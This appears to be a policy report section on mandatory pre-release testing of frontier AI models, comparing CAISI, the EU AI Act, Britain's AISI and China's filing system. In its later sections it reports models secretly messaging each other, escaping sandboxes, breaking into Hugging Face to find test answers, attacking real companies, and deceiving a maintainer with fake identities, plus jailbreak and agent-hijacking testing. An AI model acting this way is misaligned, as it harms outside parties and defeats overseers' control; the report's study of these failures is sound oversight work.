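The five agreements are evidence against the pessimistic version of the game. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in for more than a year and a half before any of their main competitors joined. If being reviewed while their competitors were not had hurt them much, they would probably have left. The most likely explanation is that CAISI's terms, with no waiting period or pass mark, place little burden on developers and bring them free expert help. For most large developers, then, the payoffs look closer to those in the version of the game where joining is worthwhile whatever the others do.

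Companies joined a scheme that required little of them, which doesn't show that they would stay in one that regularly delayed their launches. In June, the administration used export controls against Anthropic, one of CAISI's oldest partners, rather than relying on cooperation. The three companies that signed in May 2026 may also have been trying to prevent legislation, since several bills were already before Congress.

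The evidence therefore suggests that most leading developers will let government testers examine their models when doing so is little burden. There is far less reason to expect them to delay a profitable release because of what the testers find, and several have already withdrawn promises to hold back models. A legal duty to submit models would change little for the five companies that already do so, except that they could no longer stop. It would mainly affect Meta and any future developer that saw an advantage in refusing.

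Even without a law, CAISI could make the existing agreements easier to judge. Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments come with regular public reports on what each company has done. CAISI could list the models each developer submitted, with submission and release dates, without revealing the results. Outsiders could then see whether a developer had failed to submit a model or had submitted it only a few days before release.

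## How Europe, Britain and China treat developers that do not volunteer

In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The law behind the code applies to Meta anyway, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. This is the closest any case comes to testing what the United States might do about a developer that refuses to volunteer. Britain and China are useful comparisons because they are at opposite extremes. British government testers see a model only if its developer agrees, while Chinese companies must complete a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public.

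### What the AI Act requires of every developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires a developer to document how it trained and tested the model and to show the authorities this documentation on request. The developer also has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and give information to businesses that build on the model.

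Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The EU's computing threshold for such models is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so Muse Wonder Full almost certainly qualifies.

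The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is an optional way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter promises, among other things, to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new systemic-risk model by the time the model goes on the market. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

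Companies that sign the code mainly gain predictability, because they know what evidence the Commission expects. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the benefit as a presumption of compliance, but Article 53 reserves that presumption for companies that follow a harmonised European standard, and lets signatories rely on the code only until such a standard exists. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggests that companies that have not signed compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps. It also warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

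### Meta's refusal and xAI's single chapter

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it. He also noted that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the Act.

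Kaplan had a point about the code's scope, since the code describes procedures in much more detail than the Act does. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the code has to guess which other methods the Commission will accept and may not find out until officials start asking questions. Staying out does leave Meta freer to argue for a narrower reading of the Act, in court if necessary.

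Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta could also have signed only that chapter, so copyright alone cannot explain its refusal. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI all signed, and that Meta had still not done so a year later.

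### Notification without approval

The Act requires a developer to assess a powerful model and notify the Commission about it, but not to wait for approval before releasing it. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or it becomes clear that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). If the developer stays silent, the Commission can still put the model in the stricter category after learning about it some other way (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

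Suppose Meta is planning a training run and realises on 1 March that the model will cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, and it may argue in the notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. If the model is ready on 1 August and Meta has assessed and reduced the risks, Meta can release it in Europe that day, even if no official has tested it. European officials would hear about the model months earlier than the NSA would under Gottheimer's bill. But the NSA would automatically get access to it before release, while the Commission would have to ask.

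The Act treats open-weight models more strictly than the Trump administration's August framework, which exempts them. It exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) said that publishing the weights of Muse Wonder would determine Meta's obligations under the Act. Her earlier article, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), was more accurate because it noted that the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Publishing weights would therefore not excuse Meta from documenting a frontier model. A small open model such as Muse Glimmer might qualify for the exemption if its licence is open enough.

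How far the Act covers a model before release is disputed. Some lawyers believe it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Act could cover an escape like Muse Spark 1.1's, but only if it had consequences in Europe. The Commission would also learn of the fault only after the damage that screening is supposed to prevent.

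### The Commission's powers

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The table shows what it can do now, based on the European Commission's *Article 93* and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedures, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

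| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and any further information needed to check compliance | Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluate a model | Demand access to the model, including its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
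| Request measures | Tell the developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model | A demand to reduce a systemic risk needs "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation |
| Order urgent interim measures | Keep a model off the market before opening a formal case | Initial evidence of a breach, and an urgent risk of serious damage |
| Impose a fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

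The Commission can ask for access to everything that a developer's own employees can use, and can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. CAISI has none of these rights over Meta, and METR lacked some of this access even when OpenAI invited it to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

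The fines are large enough to matter to Meta. For a serious breach, it could owe 3% of its turnover, which is at least $4.8 billion. That is 1,600 times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information or obstructing an evaluation, so Meta would risk a fine by refusing to cooperate.

The interim measures come closest to the power to block a release. But the Commission can use them only if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so a model being dangerous is not enough. The Commission must also know enough about the model to make that case before the release. If Meta published a model's weights on the day it finished its own assessment, the Commission would probably have no chance to intervene.

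### How the Commission has used them

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation.

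Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). The Commission at first named none of the recipients, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). Meta may well have been among the ten asked about safety, since few developers have more advanced models, but the Commission has not publicly confirmed this. Virkkunen did name Meta in October, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, when she listed developers whose AI agents had slipped out of control.

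The first formal cases will probably concern companies that signed the code. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies to its requests. There is no public report of a similar plan for Meta, despite the incident with Muse Spark 1.1.

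So far, the Commission seems to have chosen its targets by how serious their incidents were, with little regard to who signed the code. That is sensible if it wants to reduce danger. It also means that the closer scrutiny promised for non-signatories is not yet visible in Meta's case, although the Commission could be making confidential requests.

The Commission has practical and political reasons to start slowly. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen has said that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes time and expertise. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management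 nonprofit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months have passed without a fine or a public restriction on any model.

Virkkunen told dpa that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers the system very dangerous. Under the Act, the company still makes that decision first.

### Britain's tests depend on consent

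In 2023 the United Kingdom set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to study frontier models and test them before release. It has more money than any other government body of its kind, but it has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, as CAISI does.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Once in government, it said it would seek appropriate legislation, then repeatedly postponed a bill. The institute's tests were still voluntary in September 2026, when its access to American models came under pressure from Washington.

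That month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. Enikos, relaying Politico's report in Greek, quotes a senior US official as saying this was American policy for every new frontier model. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

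Anthropic had not given the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said the model was available only to a group of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad, as soon as possible. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second model within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that it still saw some of the world's most capable models early, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release.

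So the institute kept some of its access, and the American request was for a delay, not a permanent ban, though a delay past the release date would defeat the purpose of the tests. Anthropic was an established partner that had shown no general objection to outside testing. Voluntary access can therefore fail for an important model even when the developer is usually willing, because another government has more influence over the company.

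A British law might not have solved this problem. If Britain had required access to Mythos 5.1 while the US government asked Anthropic to withhold it, Anthropic could have declined to release the model in Britain. CAISI is in a stronger position because the developers are American and the conflicting request came from its own government. The episode is better evidence that countries without leading developers cannot count on voluntary access than that CAISI's agreements will fail.

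Meta provided a more encouraging example in November, when it launched its Muse AI agent in Britain and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO had discussed Meta's legal responsibilities with the company before the launch. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, stressed that Meta still had to comply fully with data protection law. The ICO can act without Meta's consent and impose heavy fines for breaches. The scheme covers personal data and user experience but does not test whether Muse could help someone make a weapon. Even so, Meta's willingness to join fits the evidence from nuclear power that voluntary schemes work better when a regulator backs them.

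### China reviews public services before launch

China has no separate voluntary track for the companies it regulates. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public in mainland China a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

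The company first tests its own service, then submits a written report of the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with information about its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can question the service themselves before the application goes to the national regulator. The procedure is legally a filing, but it works much like licensing because a company cannot properly launch the service until officials accept the filing.

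A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 set numerical targets for the company's assessment:

- The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
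- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary questions, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. Other groups include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The document tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these dangers. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

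China's review is mainly a check on what a service tells the public. A model could pass it and still be very good at finding security flaws, because the test questions aren't designed to measure the limits of that ability. Sacks fears that a US regulator would use safety reviews to control speech, and China shows that a government can use pre-release review that way. But Chinese officials intended to control content from the start, so their system doesn't show that a review limited by statute to weapons and cyberattacks would turn into censorship.

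The rules set no overall deadline, and approvals have commonly taken months. The CAC reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. These figures show that officials can process many applications, but most of the services were far from the frontier. Testing content also takes much less expertise than trying to extract weapons knowledge from a new model. The figures leave out companies that gave up or never applied.

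The review largely does not cover open-weight releases. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer that only publishes weights for download does not appear to need a filing, although a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights does. Under the 2024 document, companies that used somebody else's model were also supposed to choose one that had already completed a filing. This gives open-weight developers a commercial reason to apply, but foreigners can still download models that have not been reviewed.

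Some Chinese experts recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The recommendation appears in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The report also asks for better arrangements for open models. It presents its authors' own views and binds neither the companies nor the Chinese government, but the tests it recommends are much closer to what CAISI does than to the filing system.

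### What Congress could learn from each system

The EU has a voluntary code, but a company that refuses to sign it must still obey the law. Congress could do the same by requiring developers to submit models for government testing and accepting a CAISI agreement as one way to comply. A company without an agreement could follow a procedure set out in the statute. Meta could then still reject CAISI's terms, but it could not avoid government testing.

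It is too early to know whether the European law has made Meta more careful. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and much of its contact with companies is confidential. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, there was no public sign that European officials had tested it first or objected. Congress also can't learn much from the Act about the effects of mandatory review before release, because the Act doesn't require such review.

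A foreign developer can also leave a market whose rules it dislikes. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models it released in 2025, did not allow people or companies based in the EU to use the models. People there could still be harmed if someone elsewhere misused them. Meta could not avoid an American law so easily, because its headquarters, most of its leading researchers and its largest data centres are in the United States.

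China's system applies to unwilling domestic companies, and its developers have remained competitive while following it. But unlike Meta in the United States, they can do little to challenge the regulator in court or campaign openly against its rules. China also blocks Meta's social networks, so its regulators have not had to deal with Meta as a holdout. The Chinese filings show that a government can make companies wait for a review, but they offer almost no evidence on whether a review can find the dangers that worry American lawmakers.

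## What tests before release can and cannot find

American and British government testers, unlike China's regulators, look mainly for dangerous abilities. They have published enough of their work to show what these tests can find and how the results can mislead.

### A CAISI evaluation from start to finish

The fullest recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, published the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's report is dated 8 July, so this was not pre-release screening. CAISI would probably use similar methods on an unreleased American model, but would need the developer to provide access.

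In this case CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. For comparison, it used OpenAI and Anthropic models through online interfaces, in versions without filters and other outer safeguards. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so the scores may understate what a model could do for someone who did.

To test hacking ability, CAISI used tasks from ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen "flags" mark its progress, from triggering a crash to running any code it chooses. The model works as an agent. It issues a command, a program called a scaffold runs the command and returns the result, and the model decides what to try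 next. In one group of tests, CAISI allowed up to 300 of these turns.

A test score means little without a comparison. Testers can ask human experts to attempt the same tasks, or measure how much better novices do with the model than without it, but both methods are slow. In CAISI's assessment, human experts served mainly to validate questions. For example, the science test GPQA Diamond, on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, contains only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Otherwise, CAISI compared the model with other models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags, versus 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

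CAISI combined such results using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In April, CAISI (2026) had placed another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

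CAISI did not judge whether Z.ai should have released GLM-5.2. A regulator with the power to block a release would have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, which no benchmark can determine.

The assessment was still useful as a check on the developer's claims. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that the model could not have seen in training, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. The gap was smaller on a well-known public test, 75.3% against 87.1%. The tests differ in other ways, but the larger gap on the private test is a good reason for government testers to keep some questions secret and not to rely on the scores that Meta or any other developer publishes.

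CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added published tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which also involve building attacks without stating a malicious purpose. A tester who used only the 30 requests would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

### What testers found and developers changed

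In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws the testers found that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access to ChatGPT Agent had helped CAISI's staff understand the design, but they attacked the released system. A review that ended on release day might have missed the flaws.

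Britain's AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful questions. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some refusals removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitor models. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

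The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI retrained some of its filters, corrected how it enforced its policies, and closed gaps that had let harmful material escape moderation. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account. This description comes from OpenAI and naturally favours the company, but AISI itself judged that the safeguards had become much stronger.

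Anthropic had a similar arrangement. CAISI and AISI each tested several versions of its filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

Testing therefore finds real faults, and developers fix them. But attacking and repairing the biological safeguards took about three months, longer than the 30 days in the June order or the 60-day maximum in Gottheimer's bill. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's proposal that developers share unfinished models.

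### Why a test can give the wrong answer

Most outside testers get much less time than AISI had with OpenAI. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Irregular, the security firm that tested Muse Spark 1.1, typically takes 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. With three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on existing tests and have little time to repeat those that fail. The 30 days in the American proposals include about 21 working days, just enough to meet the European standard.

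Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access:

- At the first level, testers can put questions to the model and read its answers, and they receive little information about how the developer built it. Testing a version without refusals still counts as this level.
- At the second, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can retrain it on their own data.
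- At the third, they have full access to the internal workings and detailed information about training, safeguards and the company's own test results.

The proposal suggests the third level of access for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and for cases where the release decision depends on the test. A regulator with a veto would therefore need deeper access than one that only writes a report. Deeper access also makes it easier for a tester to leak secrets or help someone steal the model, although testing at the company's offices would reduce that risk. The proposal draws on published research and discussions with experts, but it does not measure how many additional dangerous models the third level would catch.

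Testers' ability to retrain a model matters most when its weights are open. Testers who only questioned the finished version of Muse Spark Open would have learned little about what it could do without its refusals.

Chance also affects test results. In April 2026 AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Testers could then easily conclude that it lacked the ability, while an attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. However, AISI's simulated networks lack some of the defences of real ones,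 so a success there may overstate the danger.

Small changes in how testers set up a question can also alter the result. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) looked for the same problem in safety tests. The main experiment included 60,112 scored answers from six models on four sets of questions, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three different scaffolds.

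In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models scored 4.8 percentage points safer on bias and 19.6 points safer on sycophancy when the questions were open-ended. One model's safety score for bias could rise from 90% to 99%. If a law set the pass mark at 95%, that model would fail the multiple-choice test and pass the open-ended one without having become any safer. Part of the difference came from the scoring, because a program picked out the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones.

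Two of the scaffolds changed the average result by less than 2 points. The third lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and combines their answers. It often dropped the answer options in the process, which helps explain the fall. The effect also varied widely between models. On sycophancy, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this scaffold, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

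Gringras then estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the data were consistent with anything from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concluded that nobody should base release decisions on such a score. The study did not test hacking or weapons knowledge, and results on tasks like those in ExploitBench are less open to dispute because an attack either works or doesn't. Even so, the study gives Congress a strong reason not to write a pass mark into a statute. Congress could instead require testers to try several set-ups and publish the range of results.

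Some testing errors make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved some hacking puzzles by looking up the answers online, which CAISI discovered only by examining transcripts of the tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look safer than it is. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in the original Muse Spark.

Some abilities are discovered only after release, when millions of people try the model on tasks that no tester thought of. Developers and users also build better scaffolds, which can make an old model more capable without changing its weights. A favourable review therefore applies only to the model with the tools available at the time. Testers have reason to keep examining closed models after release, as CAISI's agreements already allow.

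### How often a warning would be right

Even a fairly good test can produce more false alarms than correct warnings if few models are dangerous. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and 2 of them are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true rates. On average, a year's results would be:

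| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Safe models | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |
| Total | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20 |

Only 1.6 of the 3.4 flags, or 47%, are correct. A model that the test does not flag still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test. A dangerous model would pass about once every two and a half years.

If every flag blocked a release, the regulator would stop more safe models than dangerous ones, but a veto could still be worthwhile if the block were short. Suppose a dangerous release does $1 billion of damage on average, and holding back a model costs its developer and customers $200 million a month. A flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous, so its expected loss is $470 million, and a month's delay is worth it if the developer can fix the fault in that time. A year's delay would cost $2.4 billion, more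 than the expected loss. For a model without a flag, the expected loss is only $24 million, so even a month's delay would cost far more than it saved.

A better use of the month is to test the flagged models again. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would again flag 1.28 dangerous models a year and only 0.18 safe ones, so about 88% of the remaining flags would be right. But the two tests together would miss 0.72 dangerous models a year instead of 0.4, so a regulator should not treat a single favourable retest as proof of safety. In practice, two tests that use the same questions and tools would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would add less than this calculation suggests.

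If developers had to submit to testing but the government could not block a release, the 1.8 false alarms would do little harm, because the developer could answer the findings and release the model. But the 1.6 correct warnings would help only if the developer acted on them, and a company that had already declined to take part in government testing might point out that such warnings were wrong more often than right.

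The error rates therefore support compulsory testing more strongly than a long ban based on a test result. They are also compatible with a power to delay a release briefly while testers check a serious finding. That power is most valuable for open-weight models.

### Models that never reach release

Testers can only examine models that someone gives them. The most serious incident of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI would never have submitted for a pre-release review. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and described one of them as a "pre-release model". A week later, it explained that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

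OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Copies of the model that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and some copies found ways to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its hacking tests.

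By 8 July the copies had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks mentioned in the messages, 93% were among those 198. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, more than two months after the first message. OpenAI has since locked away the prototype, tightened the isolation of its test systems and put more computing power into monitoring what its models write as they reason.

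A duty to submit models before public release would not have applied to the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part in the break-in, but the version involved refused less often than the one customers use, so a review of the public version might not have revealed the problem either.

Some of the bills in Congress would cover internal deployment as well as release. That would help when a company uses a finished model for its own research months before selling it. But such screening would have come too late for much of what happened at OpenAI, because the copies first communicated and reached the internet during training, before there was a finished model to examine. Screening at release can't replace embedded evaluators or prompt reports of smaller incidents to regulators, either of which would have a better chance of revealing such behaviour.

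### When the test causes the harm

In a hacking test, the testers instruct a model with weakened safeguards to attack something. If they set up the test incorrectly, the model may attack a real target.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The tests ran in an environment that Irregular had built. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the companies.

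- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning recognised at some point that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
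- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed any of them until late July. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic could have found the breaches months earlier by reading its own records.

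Meta's incident became public on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta's statement that it learned of the breach from Irregular. Meta did not name the model, but people familiar with the matter told The Information it was Muse Spark 1.1. The day before Meta's announcement, OpenAI (2026) had reported that one of its models also exploited a real website during one of Irregular's tests.

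Irregular attributed the incidents disclosed after Anthropic's to the same issue. Its engineers had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real web address, which the models could reach. According to Irregular, most frontier models would have found the site easy to break into, so the breach does little to show that Muse Spark 1.1 was unusually dangerous. It much more strongly suggests that Meta relied on a contractor's precautions and had no effective check of its own.

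Such failures are hard to spot. Irregular runs thousands of simulations for each model, and incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary security software helps little because the records of a hacking test are full of deliberate attacks.

Government testers have had the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, the models took 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused.

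AISI had given the models internet access so that they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker, but had not told them how they could use it. Some of the instructions also contained an error that made the task look impossible within the rules, although Mythos 5 broke the rules in some runs without that error. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no lasting harm, but admitted that such harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. It is now adding tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that every task has a permitted solution.

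These incidents do not make a good case against testing. AISI learned that a model might deceive strangers to complete a task, which the public would want a tester to find. But compulsory review would give more testers, including some with less experience than AISI, access to more models with weakened safeguards. A developer legally required to hand over its model could also reasonably ask who would pay if the government's test damaged another company.

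Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked Zuckerberg for a full timeline and the model's instructions. In her letter (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026), she also called for federal standards for testing and containment, and for a duty to disclose incidents. Congress should apply those standards to government testers and private contractors as well as to developers. Banning internet access altogether would go too far, since real attackers use the internet and we would learn little from some tests without it. Testers could instead allow only the connections a task needs, watch each run live, and stop it as soon as the model contacts anything else.

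## What mandatory review would cost

Watching every test live requires paying skilled staff, but public spending is probably the smallest of the main drawbacks of mandatory review. Users and developers would also lose time, large firms might gain an advantage over small ones, and American developers could fall behind foreign rivals.

### Staff and public money

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million government loan spread over two years brings the year's total to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times that funding and more than three times the staff.

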